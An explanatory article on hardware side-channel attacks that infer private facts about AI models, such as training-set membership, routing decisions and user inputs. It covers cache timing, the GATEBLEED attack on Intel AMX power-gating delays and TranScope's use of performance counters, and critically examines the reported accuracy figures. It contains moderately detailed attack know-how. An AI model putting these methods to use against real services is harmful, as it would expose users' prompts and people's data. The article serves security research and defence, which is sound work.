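# Hardware-level privacy attacks on AI systems, and why chip redesigns and microcode patches are slow and costly fixes

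## What is a hardware-level privacy attack on an AI system?

A hardware-level privacy attack on an AI system is an attempt to learn something private about a model, its training data or its users by measuring how a chip behaves while it runs the model. The attacker may time an instruction, record how much power the processor draws, or work out which parts of memory another program has accessed. These measurements can sometimes reveal what a person typed into a chatbot, or whether a particular medical record was in the model's training data. The attack can work even if the software has no bugs. Every program takes time, uses energy and moves data, and if any of these varies with a secret, anyone who can measure the variation learns something about the secret.

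Security researchers have studied such leaks for decades, mostly as a way to steal encryption keys. The work on AI models is newer. In *Cache Telepathy* (2018, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2020), Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas timed a processor's cache, the small, fast memory close to the cores, and used the timings to narrow the possible designs of one neural network from more than 10<sup>35</sup> to 16.

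### The layers of a server

A model that answers questions over the internet runs on top of several layers of software and hardware. The model and the code that serves it are the application, and beneath them the operating system divides memory and processor time among programs. In a cloud data centre, a hypervisor below the operating system splits a physical server into several virtual machines, so unrelated customers can rent parts of the same chip. The next layer down is firmware, which sets up the server before the operating system starts. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's specific hardware. Microcode is a low-level program inside the processor that controls how some instructions run, and the vendor can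 replace part of it. At the bottom are the silicon circuits, which nobody can alter once the chip has left the factory.

The protections in this stack are mostly rules about access to data. If one program tries to read another's memory, the processor checks tables set up by the operating system and blocks the read. No comparable rule exists for timing, because the contract between hardware and software doesn't cover it. This contract, the instruction set architecture, lists the instructions a processor accepts and the result each must produce. Heiser (2018) explains in *For Safety's Sake* that it contains everything a programmer needs to write a program that computes the right answer, but leaves out how long the computation takes. The omission suits chip designers, who can add caches, predictors and power-saving circuits (together, the microarchitecture) without forcing anyone to rewrite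 software. But it also means that the operating system lacks a full description of the traces one program leaves in the chip for the next, and often has no instruction for clearing them.

Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018), in *No Security Without Time Protection*, tested three Intel processors and one Arm processor from 2011 to 2015. They applied every clearing operation the instruction set offered, then checked whether one program could still signal to another through state left in the hardware. At least one such path survived on all four chips. A later microcode patch from Intel closed the remaining paths on the newer Intel chips, but only when combined with a flush of the entire cache. That flush took up to 12 milliseconds on one of the test machines, too long to repeat at every switch between programs. The chips are old, and the exact leaks will differ on a current server. Still, the experiment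 shows that the operating system could not close the paths with the tools it had, and that the vendor could supply better tools when it chose to.

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, judge that taking away the attacker's clock is infeasible except in extremely constrained settings, because ordinary programs need to tell the time. Designers also cannot simply remove the parts that leak information. A cache speeds up a program only because its contents depend on what ran recently, and that dependence also leaks information about what ran.

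### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is a measurable by-product of computation from which someone can infer a secret. The simplest example is the time a processor takes to get a value, which a program can measure. The processor gets the value quickly if it is already in the cache, but fetching it from main memory often takes a hundred cycles longer, or tens of nanoseconds on a 3 GHz chip.

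Suppose an attacker's program and a victim's program use the same copy of a software library, as happens when a system merges identical pages of memory to save space. The attacker pushes one line of the library out of the cache, waits a moment, then reads the line and times the read. If the read is fast, another program has used the line in the meantime. If the line holds code that runs only for a certain kind of input, the attacker now has a good idea what kind of input the victim received, despite reading only memory it had permission to read. A variant works without shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, then later times reads of that data to see how much the victim has displaced, since displaced data takes longer to read.

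A covert channel uses the same by-product to leak information deliberately. The chapter *Side Channels* in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* distinguishes this from a side channel, where the leak is accidental. For example, a program that handles confidential files and has no network access could still pass them to an accomplice program on the same chip, one bit at a time, by filling the cache to send a one and leaving it alone to send a zero.

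Ge and colleagues treat the speed of a covert channel as the worst case for how much information can get through, because the sender cooperates. A victim program running normally sends a much noisier signal, so a fast covert channel doesn't prove that the victim leaks anything useful. It is still a reason for concern, because Spectre, one of a family of attacks made public in 2018, makes an innocent program act as the sender.

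### What an AI workload has to hide

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists users' prompts, retrieved documents, conversation history and model weights among the things an AI service must protect. Research on side channels adds several facts about the model's behaviour. The table sorts the main secrets by whether the machine serving the model holds them in memory.

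| Secret | Why it matters | Does the serving machine hold it as data? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | They contain whatever users type or attach, including medical and business details | Yes, at least while it processes the request |
| Answers | They often reveal the question, and even their length or a refusal can be telling | Yes, at least while it produces them |
| Weights and architecture | They are the developer's main asset and make other attacks easier | Yes |
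| Routing decisions | They show which parts of a model worked on an input, and so hint at the input | Briefly, as intermediate values |
| User attributes | Traits such as age or illness may follow from what a user submits | Only if the user stated them |
| Training-set membership | It links a person or a copyrighted work to the training data | No |

The right-hand column follows a distinction made by Joshua Kalyanapu, first author of the research on GATEBLEED, an attack that exploits power saving in the matrix unit of recent Intel server processors. In NC State's announcement of the attack, *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, he uses "security attack" only for the theft of things stored in a system's memory, such as the model itself. He calls it a "privacy attack" when the attacker obtains facts that the system does not store but that the model's behaviour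 reveals.

*GATEBLEED*, a follow-up article by Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, classifies attacks by whether the secret exists as bytes and whether the attacker observes the model's official outputs or the hardware. Cache Telepathy, Spectre and the related Meltdown attack recover stored bytes by observing hardware. Older attacks on training data infer unstored facts from a model's outputs. *GATEBLEED* places its own attack in the remaining useful category, inferring unstored facts from hardware.

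The grid's distinction matters in practice because encrypting memory or wiping registers protects bytes, but doesn't protect a fact that never existed as bytes on that machine. The boundary is less clean than the grid suggests. A model that picks one of several internal paths must compute the choice, which is briefly a number in the processor. Membership in the training data is a better example of a fact that never existed as bytes on the machine, although the developer may well keep the training data itself on another machine. The terminology is also narrower than common usage, since stealing a prompt is plainly a breach of privacy even though the prompt was in memory.

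### Membership inference and models that take shortcuts

Membership inference means determining whether a given record was in a model's training data. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the study also learns their diagnosis, without recovering any of the record.

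The method relies on the fact that models tend to fit the examples they were trained on more closely than new ones. In the simplest version that NIST describes, the attacker calculates the model's error on the record in question and guesses "member" if the error is below the average for training examples. In a version that takes more computation, the attacker trains many imitation models on known data to learn how outputs for members and non-members differ. The strongest attacks generally use confidence scores, which are the model's numerical estimates of how likely its answer is to be right. Many services now withhold these scores, but withholding them helps less if an attacker can estimate them from the chip.

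Two rates describe the accuracy of a membership test. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags as members. Neither means much alone, since a test that labels everything a member has a true positive rate of 100%.

How far to trust a single flag depends on a further number, the proportion *p* of members among the records tested:

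share of flags that are correct = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 15%. If half of 1,000 records are members, it flags 400 members and 75 others, so 84% of its flags are correct. If only ten of the 1,000 are members, it flags eight members and about 149 others, and only 5% of its flags are correct. Experiments often use sets with a large share of members, but someone searching a big archive for the few items used to train a model is closer to the second case and needs a low false positive rate more than a high overall accuracy.

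Some models save time and energy by doing less computation when they are confident, which makes their confidence visible in hardware. A network with early exits, for example, processes an input layer by layer and stops as soon as an intermediate result clears a confidence threshold. Kalyanapu and colleagues built a small image classifier of this type with six layers and an exit after the second. Training examples tend to produce confident results and exit early, so a short run is a hint that the input was in the training data, though an easy input that the model has never seen may also exit early.

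A mixture of experts instead saves work by using only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, for each piece of the input. A small component called a router chooses which ones. Because the choice depends on the input, anyone who finds out which experts ran learns something about what the user sent. If the experts differ in size, the choice also changes how long the chip is busy. Engineers call both types of model adaptive networks.

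### Where the attacker stands

The danger of any of these leaks depends heavily on what the attacker can reach. Four positions cover the attacks in the literature.

An attacker **over the network** has no access to the server itself. They can send queries to the model and time the replies, or monitor the connection between a user and the service and record the timing and size of encrypted packets. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes both kinds of attack on chatbots. Nearly anyone can attack this way, but delays elsewhere on the network make the timing measurements less precise.

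A **co-located attacker without privileges** runs an ordinary program on the same machine as the victim, with no administrator rights. The most precise form of GATEBLEED requires the attacker's program to run on the same core as the victim's, while Cache Telepathy requires only the same chip. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), the attacker's program runs on a different graphics processor in the same server and estimates the length of a language model's answers. On a personal computer, any installed application is already in this position. In a cloud, the attacker must first get a program placed beside the victim's. Yan and colleagues assume, based on earlier work, that the attacker can do this, and add that an attacker is hard to pick out on services that let customers upload their own code. The assumption that the attacker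 can get placed beside the victim is worth checking in every experiment of this kind.

The **owner of the machine** is the cloud operator, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. An owner can normally read a customer's memory directly, and needs side channels only when the customer uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose contents are meant to stay hidden even from the owner. Forough and colleagues call the malicious operator the main adversary that TEEs are designed to defeat, and list timing, cache contention and page faults among the signals that may still leak. An owner can also measure those signals more easily than another customer can, because the owner decides which programs run, where and when.

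An attacker with **physical access**, such as a technician, a thief or the owner, can touch the equipment and directly probe memory modules and the links between chips. For that reason, *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting model weights on graphics processors, separates physical access from co-location. The attacker can also measure heat, power draw, radio emissions and sound. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) notes that exploiting these signals generally takes physical access or at least proximity. However, software can sometimes exploit power draw without either, because processors contain their own power meters. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, Platypus, that used Intel's meter to extract secrets from a TEE with software alone.

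## How can a chip's power saving reveal what a model was trained on?

An operator can stop Platypus by restricting access to the processor's power meter, but GATEBLEED doesn't need the meter. A chip that switches off idle parts to save energy takes extra time to switch them on again, so a program can tell whether a part was recently in use by timing a single instruction. Kalyanapu and colleagues, six researchers at NC State University and one at Intel Labs, presented the attack at the MICRO computer architecture conference in October 2025. Among other things, they used it to guess whether a given sentence was in a small language model's training data.

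### Five wake-up delays

Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices. To speed this up, Intel built a matrix unit called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) into the cores of its fourth-generation Xeon server processors and kept it in the fifth and sixth generations. AMX has eight 1 KB registers, which hold blocks of a matrix. One instruction multiplies two blocks, and the unit can do up to 1,024 multiplications and additions of 8-bit numbers per clock cycle. This takes a lot of power, so the core cuts the unit's supply when it is idle, a technique called power gating. Darsh Asher, one of the researchers, said in NC State's announcement that almost every major chip company uses power gating somewhere in its processors.

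Intel had not documented how AMX powers down. Kalyanapu and colleagues worked it out by running one multiplication, waiting, and timing the next one. As they lengthened the wait, the time for the second multiplication rose in steps, from about 50 cycles to 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000. On their server, that range is 25 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds. The unit seems to shut down in stages, and each deeper stage takes longer to reverse.

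These differences are large for a side channel. AVX-512, an older arithmetic unit in Intel's processors, also takes time to wake, but only about 150 cycles. An attacker who times AMX can therefore use a less precise clock and fewer repeated measurements.

### From a familiar input to a slow probe

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a sentence was in a model's training data. The model has 24 layers, but stops after layer 12 if it is already confident. The attacker sends the sentence to the model as an ordinary query, and also runs a small program on the same core as the model. The operating system alternates between the two programs. Each time the attacker's program runs, it times one AMX multiplication.

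If the sentence is unfamiliar, the model usually works through all 24 layers. This keeps AMX powered, so the attacker's multiplications take about 50 cycles each. If the sentence is familiar, the model is more likely to reach the confidence threshold at layer 12 and stop. AMX then sits idle and powers down, and the attacker's next multiplication can take thousands of cycles. A slow probe therefore suggests that the model was confident enough to exit early, and so that the sentence was in the training data. The probe powers AMX back up, so the attacker has to leave it idle for a while before measuring again.

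The same method works on a mixture-of-experts model if the experts differ in size. A larger expert keeps AMX busy longer, so a larger share of the attacker's probes are fast.

The hardware very reliably produces a slow probe after an early exit, but training examples only tend to exit early. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) provide independent evidence of this tendency in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*. They trained image classifiers and other networks with two to six exits, and found that training examples tended to leave at the early exits and unseen examples at the late ones, though the two groups overlapped.

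### How the researchers traced the delay

A slow multiplication could have several causes, and each would call for a different fix. One possible cause is that processors change their clock speed with load, which an earlier attack called Hertzbleed exploits. To test this, Kalyanapu and colleagues turned off Turbo Boost, which raises the clock speed automatically, and fixed the clock at a range of speeds. The five steps appeared at every speed, and even at 800 MHz a gap of 9,000 cycles remained.

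Whole cores also go into sleep states when idle. Disabling these states in the server's settings left the steps unchanged, but a related setting, an enhanced idle state called C1E, did have an effect. With C1E on, and with the test program sleeping between multiplications instead of running an empty loop, the longest delay fell from 20,000 cycles to 9,000, which is still easy to measure.

Changing the numbers in the matrices made no difference to the five steps. Thor, a separate attack by several of the same researchers, does use a small dependence of timing on the numbers when AMX is in its lowest power state, but that dependence doesn't explain the steps. The delay also appeared in the multiplication instruction alone, which reads only from registers. This counts against prefetching, in which a processor guesses which data a program will need and loads it into the cache early. Prefetching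 was a possible cause because filling an AMX register normally involves the cache.

The researchers also measured power, because ruling out other causes doesn't prove that power gating is responsible. They ran a program that multiplied and then waited just long enough to hold AMX at a chosen step, and compared it with the same program without the multiplication. The processor's power draw fell in stages from 142.08 watts with AMX fully on to 138.49 watts at the deepest step, in line with the delays. Intel confirmed the findings, and the conference's reviewers of research code verified the results.

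Finding the cause of the delay also matters in practice. If clock speed or core sleep states had caused it, an operator could have removed the delay by changing a setting.

### Why the usual defences miss the signal

Developers can hide the timing of an adaptive network by padding it. When the model exits early, the software runs dummy instructions until the full running time has passed, so every input takes the same time. Li and colleagues propose a version with less overhead, TimeGuard, which adds a random-looking delay to each answer. Repeating an input produces the same delay, so an attacker can't average it away.

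Both defences hide how long the model takes to answer, but GATEBLEED measures whether AMX has been active. Ordinary dummy instructions don't use AMX, so the unit still powers down during the padding. To hide the exit, the padding would have to include real AMX work, which gives up some of the energy savings. Kalyanapu and colleagues also argue that even running every expert for every input would leave a trace. This is hard to reconcile with their discussion of defences, where they treat running all the experts as a form of constant-time programming and reject it because it is too slow. If every input causes the same AMX work, there should be no difference to measure.

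Hiding the model's confidence scores doesn't help either, because an early exit already shows that the confidence was above the threshold.

Differentially private training may still protect against GATEBLEED, although Kalyanapu and colleagues list it among the defences that no longer apply in their 2026 follow-up article. They argue that it protects the model's outputs, which GATEBLEED does not use, but they report no experiment on a model trained this way. Their argument is sound for methods that only add noise to the outputs. But differentially private training adds noise while the model is learning, and limits how much any one record can change the weights. The exit decision and the chip's timing both depend on the weights, so the limit should carry over to both, provided that the developer also chose the exit threshold without leaking training data.

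The limit is a simple inequality. For a privacy parameter ε, and ignoring a very small correction, every membership test must satisfy:

true positive rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false positive rate

GATEBLEED's main membership test found 78% of the members with a false positive rate of 16%. Under differential privacy with ε = 1, no attack with that false positive rate could find more than about 43%, whether it used outputs, timing or anything else. Finding 78% is possible only if ε is above about 1.6. Strong differential privacy should therefore weaken the membership attack, usually with some loss of model accuracy. A loose setting such as ε = 8 guarantees very little, because the inequality then allows any result. Neither would hide which expert handled a user's prompt, because the guarantee covers training records and not queries.

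Software that watches for side-channel attacks also misses GATEBLEED most of the time. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested three research detectors that look for suspicious patterns in performance counters, which are registers that count events such as cache misses. The detectors recognised five earlier attacks 63% to 100% of the time, but GATEBLEED only 6% to 10% of the time, even after retraining. GATEBLEED is hard to detect because it consists mostly of waiting and the processor has only one counter for AMX activity.

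### What the experiments measured

On a server with a fourth-generation Xeon, the researchers tested whether the attacker could tell three things: which expert had run, whether a model had exited early, and whether an input was in the training data.

The first test used a mixture of two experts with the same width. One had 24 layers and the other had between 10 and 22. Researchers trained the model on 784 English sentences and kept 300 others for testing. The attacker's accuracy depended heavily on the difference in depth between the experts.

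| Difference in layers | 8 or more | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 69% | 46% |

Guessing between two experts is right about 50% of the time, so the leak had disappeared when the experts differed by only two layers. Kalyanapu and colleagues say they modeled their design on Mixtral, a well-known open model, but Mixtral's experts are all the same size, so the difference between them is zero. The result applies better to models with experts of unequal size, which some researchers have proposed, or to models that use more experts for harder inputs.

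For the early-exit test, the researchers trained a six-layer image classifier, with an exit after the second layer, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made the early exit and the full path take essentially the same time, so ordinary timing could not tell them apart. Across 20,000 trials, the attacker still identified the path correctly 99.72% of the time, with a false positive rate of 0.54%. The signal again depended on how much work the model skipped. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 1.0 when the exit skipped four layers and 0.85 when it skipped two.

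The 99.72% measures how well the attacker detects an early exit, not how well they identify training data. In the follow-up article, Kalyanapu and colleagues also report 99% for membership inference on this classifier, without true and false positive rates. A result that high would be surprising, because small networks classify new MNIST digits almost as well as the digits they were trained on, and many unseen digits would therefore probably exit early too.

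The main membership result comes from a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This one had 24 layers, with an exit after the twelfth. The researchers used the same 784 training sentences and 300 test sentences. The attack was right 81% of the time, identifying 78% of the training sentences and wrongly flagging 16% of the others.

The two publications give different sources for this number. The original paper and Kalyanapu and colleagues' conference slides attribute it to the early-exit Transformer. The follow-up article attributes it to the mixture of experts, and says the asymmetry between the experts was deliberate, with training sentences going disproportionately to the smaller one. If so, part of the accuracy comes from the router's design. In the same article, the researchers call both the 100% for expert choice and the 81% for membership upper bounds, given their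 routing function and noise level.

### How much is a positive verdict worth?

As with any membership test, the share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the tested records were in the training data. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, and one in 100 was in the training data. At the reported rates, the attack would flag 78 of the 100 members and 1,584 of the 9,900 other articles. Only 78 of the 1,662 flags, about 4.7%, would be correct.

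Kalyanapu and colleagues report a much higher precision of 0.89, meaning that 89% of the flags in their test were correct. With a true positive rate of 78% and a false positive rate of 16%, this precision implies that about 62% of the tested sentences were members. An even split between members and non-members would have given a precision of 0.83.

Better measurements would do little to reduce these errors. When the researchers separately tested exit detection on the Transformer, the attacker was right every time. The mistakes in the membership test therefore seem to come mainly from the model, because some training sentences don't exit early and some unseen sentences do. An unseen sentence that exits early will normally do so on every repeat, so sending it 100 times doesn't correct the error.

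Testing many related records is more promising. Suppose a publisher has 100 passages from a book, and the developer trained on either all of them or none. At the reported rates, about 78 passages would exit early if the developer had trained on them, and about 16 if it had not. But a book in plain, predictable prose might cause many early exits even if the model had never seen it. To make a convincing case, the publisher would need to compare them with similar passages that were certainly not in the training data, such as the author's unpublished drafts.

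### How far the result extends to larger models

The follow-up article labels the membership result "Billion-param LLM", but the dimensions in the original paper suggest that the model probably had 10 to 20 million parameters, around a hundredth of the labeled size. Each layer has a hidden size and an intermediate size of 256. A standard Transformer layer with those dimensions has roughly 4 × 256² weights for attention and 2 × 256² for the rest, or about 393,000 in total, so 24 layers have about 9.4 million. The table that converts words into numbers adds more, but even a vocabulary of 30,000 words would add only 7.7 million.

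The size of the training set matters at least as much. The model had about 12,000 weights for every training sentence, so it could easily memorise its data, and memorisation makes members stand out. Large language models train on vastly more text and see much of it only once or a few times, so the difference in confidence between members and non-members is likely to be smaller. In NC State's announcement, Asher argues that deeper networks are more vulnerable. Early exits are plausibly easier to detect in deeper networks because they can skip more work, but they don't necessarily reveal more about the training data.

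The attack also has several practical requirements:

- The model must run on a processor with AMX, and the attacker's program must get time on the same core.
- The amount of AMX work must depend on the input. A model that always runs the same layers has no exit to detect.
- The attacker must already have the record in question, and must be able to send it to the model.
- Other AMX work on the core must not drown out the signal.

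The last point could be a serious obstacle on a busy server, where services often process several users' requests together in a batch. If one input exits early while others in the batch continue, AMX stays on. The published experiments don't cover this case, models spread across many cores, or the graphics processors on which most large language models run.

Kalyanapu and colleagues searched popular machine learning libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and Hugging Face's, and found more than a dozen places where a private value decides whether or how long AMX runs. Besides exits and experts, these include code that skips work when a user repeats an earlier prompt. The researchers built working attacks for only some of them, and according to the follow-up article, such code is necessary but not sufficient for an attack.

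A remote version of GATEBLEED steals data from a server's memory but doesn't reveal what was in the training data. It uses a Spectre attack to leak the data through AMX delays, at about 0.07 bits per second over a single network hop. The server must already contain code with a suitable Spectre weakness. A later firmware update weakens this version but leaves the local attacks on AI models working.

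### Was GATEBLEED the first attack of its kind?

For models without padding, an attacker may not need AMX. In one of the researchers' tests, the Transformer's response times for members and non-members differed by about 500,000 cycles, or a quarter of a millisecond. Waking AMX takes at most 20,000 cycles, so most of this gap probably comes from skipping layers, which would save time on any chip. Several groups had studied such timing differences before 2025.

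Li and colleagues used early exits for membership inference in 2022. They timed each model's answers to tell which exit an image had taken, with almost 100% accuracy when each model had a graphics processor to itself. Accuracy was often lower, and varied more, when four models shared one. Combining the exit with the model's usual output raised the attack's accuracy from 68% to 77% in one case where the attacker knew the exit directly, and attackers who inferred the exit from timing did about as well. However, networks with several exits leaked less than ordinary ones to standard membership attacks, which ignore timing. For one network, the attack's accuracy fell from 71% to 54%.

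Akinsanya and Brennan (2024), in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, studied what timing reveals about a user's input. Their attacker sends the service many test images to learn how long each kind takes, then times its encrypted replies to a user on the same computer network. The researchers tested six types of adaptive network. In the clearest medical example, a network classified photographs of skin moles as benign or malignant. For the 23% of images in one timing group, the attacker guessed the right class 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The attacker was still right 86% of the time when the researchers moved the service to a Google data centre about 700 miles away. Ordinary networks, which do the same work for every image, gave results close to chance.

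However, for another network in the same study, with ten classes to choose from, the attacker's overall accuracy rose only from 10% to 16%. *FedLeaks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2026) likewise notes that not all adaptive networks are vulnerable to timing attacks.

Akinsanya and Brennan's 2024 attack infers facts about a user's current input, whereas GATEBLEED tests whether data was in the training set. The 2024 attack measures the model's total response time, which good padding would hide. GATEBLEED works on a padded model and needs no access to its answers, but its attacker has to share a core with the model, while the 2024 attacker only has to watch network traffic.

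Earlier attacks also used timing. *Whispering MLaaS* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2023) describes a timing attack on the privacy of people who use neural networks. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* describes attacking an object detector to infer facts about a dataset "based solely on timing leakage".

In NC State's announcement, Kalyanapu calls GATEBLEED "the first vulnerability that allows successfully attacking AI privacy via hardware". That claim is too broad, because he counts attributes of a user's input as private facts, and earlier hardware attacks had already revealed such attributes. Akinsanya and Brennan's review lists attacks that used cache events or power consumption to learn the class of an input, and one by Wei and colleagues that recovered the input image itself from power measurements. In their research poster, Kalyanapu and colleagues claim more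 narrowly that GATEBLEED is the first attack to exploit power gating in an AI accelerator to leak private information, which none of this earlier work contradicts.

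## Do models that do the same work for every input leak as well?

Most language models send every piece of text through the same layers in the same order, so GATEBLEED has no early exit to detect. In *TRANSCOPE*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) compared running times for familiar and unfamiliar inputs on models from the GPT and BERT families and found that they differed by no more than 1.2%.

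A model that performs the same steps for every input still multiplies different numbers and reads different parts of memory. Researchers presented at least four attacks in 2026 that exploit these differences. They show that such models leak information about their inputs, and that small ones can leak whether an input was in the training data. The evidence that large language models leak training data membership this way is much weaker.

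### From training text to memory addresses

The TranScope attack starts with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens (words and word fragments) and replaces each with a number. Developers build a tokenizer by running an algorithm over a large body of text. Common words get their own tokens, and the most common tend to get the lowest numbers.

The model looks up each number in its embedding table, which holds one row of values per token. In the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a row has 768 values of four bytes each, or 3,072 bytes. The rows are stored in memory in order, so tokens with similar numbers have rows close together.

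Kalyanapu and colleagues illustrate this with two headlines. In the one about COVID-19, "China" and "virus" are numbered 2859 and 3142, so their rows are about 0.9 MB apart. In the one about the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, "Kyiv" and "invasion" are numbered 27631 and 18204, so their rows are about 29 MB apart.

The distance matters because a processor has to translate the addresses that programs use into physical locations in memory. It translates one block of memory, or page, at a time and keeps recent translations in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The lookup is fast if the translation for a row's page is in the TLB. Otherwise, the processor must do a page-table walk, a search through a set of tables in memory that takes roughly 200 cycles.

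How well this explanation works depends on page size. An ordinary 4 KB page holds little more than one row, so nearly any two different words fall on different pages, however close their numbers. A large 2 MB page holds about 680 rows, so "China" and "virus" would probably share one, while "Kyiv" and "invasion" would be about 14 pages apart. The walks that differed in the experiments were for large pages.

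On the 110-million-parameter BERT, unfamiliar inputs caused about 20 extra walks, which took 4,000 of 52 million cycles, or less than 0.01% of the running time. Timing the model wouldn't detect this difference, but a performance counter records every walk, so padding the running time doesn't hide the extra ones.

The researchers recorded more than 290 counters, along with power and energy, on a fourth-generation Xeon. At least 27 counters differed between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, including counts of cache misses and stalled instructions. A small neural network used all the measurements to classify each input as familiar or unfamiliar. Intel reproduced the results after the researchers reported them in July 2026.

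The tokenizer can't be the whole explanation. On the largest BERT model, the number of page-table walks stayed flat, yet the attack still separated the two groups perfectly. Vision Transformers, which classify images and have no vocabulary to look up, also showed differences. The largest was in how often the processor used microcode for floating-point numbers that need special handling.

### What the accuracy figures measure

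Kalyanapu and colleagues report headline results of 98% accuracy, 99.8% accuracy with an AUC of 0.995, and an AUC of 0.9. The AUC is the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the detailed results, accuracy depends heavily on what the researchers used as non-members.

| "Member" text | "Non-member" text | Models | Accuracy |
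|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Random tokens | BERT, 4 million to 340 million parameters | 84–100% |
| Film reviews | Random tokens | GPT-2, 124 million to 1.5 billion | 82–100% |
| Film reviews | Random tokens | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion | 94–99% |
| Enron emails | Medical research grants | BERT, three smallest | 69–80% |
| Medical research grants | Enron emails | BERT, three smallest | 67–80% |

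The random tokens are gibberish, drawn from the whole vocabulary with equal probability. The 16 results against gibberish average about 96%, so 98% is typical for this test and 99.8% is close to the best. The AUC of 0.9 is about the lowest against gibberish. It comes from a comparison with PETAL, an earlier attack with a previously reported AUC of 0.6.

The researchers also report 98% accuracy in telling the emails from the grants. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 67% to 80% in their own table, or with their remark that error rates for these pairs stay elevated at every model size, so the lower figures are safer to rely on.

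Even these figures could be too high. For the film-review test on BERT, the researchers measured each of 200 texts ten times, then used 80% of the 2,000 measurements to train the attack and the rest to test it. They don't mention keeping all ten measurements of a text on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the attack could have done well partly by recognising texts from its training data.

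The leak broadly grows with model size for BERT, but the results for GPT-2 and Pythia don't support Kalyanapu and colleagues' argument that larger models leak more. Attack accuracy on GPT-2 fell from 100% at 355 million parameters to 82% at 1.5 billion, and Pythia shows no clear trend. For the three smallest BERT models, accuracy was lower with software that uses the AMX accelerator (81% to 88%) than with software that doesn't (84% to 100%), although they also argue that such accelerators magnify the leak.

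### Unfamiliar text or unseen text?

None of these tests compares texts from a model's training set with similar texts from outside it. An attack can distinguish film reviews from gibberish without detecting membership, because it would probably classify a new film review as training data too. Researchers call this kind of difference between two groups a distribution shift.

Kalyanapu and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat "unlike the training data" as equivalent to "not in the training data", and give three reasons. Ordinary language is so repetitive that members and non-members overlap anyway. Earlier membership attacks on language models also relied mostly on distribution shifts, according to a review by Meeus and colleagues that they cite. Finally, they argue that for safety, whether a developer trained on John Doe's social security number matters much more than whether it trained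 on one exact sentence containing the number.

The first reason explains why membership inference on language models is hard, but an attack that avoids this difficulty measures something other than membership. Meeus and colleagues were criticizing the field, so their finding is a weak justification for repeating the practice they criticized. The third reason counts against TranScope, because two social security numbers that differ in one digit look equally familiar or unfamiliar, and a test of resemblance can't reveal which of them was in the training data.

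The proposed mechanism raises another doubt. In the film-review test, BERT used its standard tokenizer, which was built before the researchers trained the model on the reviews, so training on a review couldn't have changed that review's token numbers. In the test with emails and grants, the researchers built a new tokenizer from whichever collection they treated as familiar, which makes the effect more likely to appear.

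Anyone with the tokenizer can also calculate the distances between token numbers without measuring a chip or running the model. Kalyanapu and colleagues plot these distances for BERT, and they already differ between familiar and unfamiliar texts. To show that the hardware measurements add information, TranScope would have to outperform a classifier that uses only the token numbers.

Software attacks do much worse when members and non-members are similar. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* tests an attack called CAMIA on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using scientific papers for both groups. CAMIA found 32% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, up from 20% for the best earlier attack. TranScope's 99% on the same model came from distinguishing film reviews from gibberish, so the two results don't show that hardware reveals more than software.

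The test on *New York Times* articles comes closer to a real dispute. Kalyanapu and colleagues ran a GPT model on articles from 2019 to 2023, treating those from 2019 as possible training data and the later ones as certainly outside it. The 2019 articles caused 12% fewer TLB misses. They also caused fewer reads from outside the processor core, though the researchers give the reduction as 56% in one place and about 90% in another. Running time again stayed almost constant.

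Articles from different years also cover different events in different words. An article from 2014 about shelling in eastern Ukraine would share much of its vocabulary with one from 2022, even though only the first could have been in the training data. The researchers describe a steady trend over publication date, as gradual changes in vocabulary would produce. Membership in the training data should instead cause a jump at the cutoff, because articles from 2020 and 2023 are both absent from it.

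The cutoff itself is doubtful. The researchers give it as October 2019 in one passage and November 2019 in another, but they cite GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on pages from web links posted no later than December 2017. If they tested the standard GPT-2, the 2019 articles were not in the training data either, and membership can't explain the difference they measured.

### Could the counters serve as copyright evidence?

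TranScope's main user is an auditor who runs the model on a machine they own. Kalyanapu and colleagues consider this the most realistic position in side-channel research, because anyone who downloads a model has it. The auditor doesn't have to place a program on the same machine as a victim's or evade a cloud provider's controls, and the developer doesn't have to know about the test.

The researchers also expect more companies to ship models as closed programs that run on the customer's computer, and name Apple's and Adobe's as examples. Such a program can hide its weights and confidence scores. Some attacks need only the model's answers, but many of these require thousands of queries or a second model of similar size. TranScope can work from a single query. The researchers chose a CPU because it has far more counters than a graphics processor.

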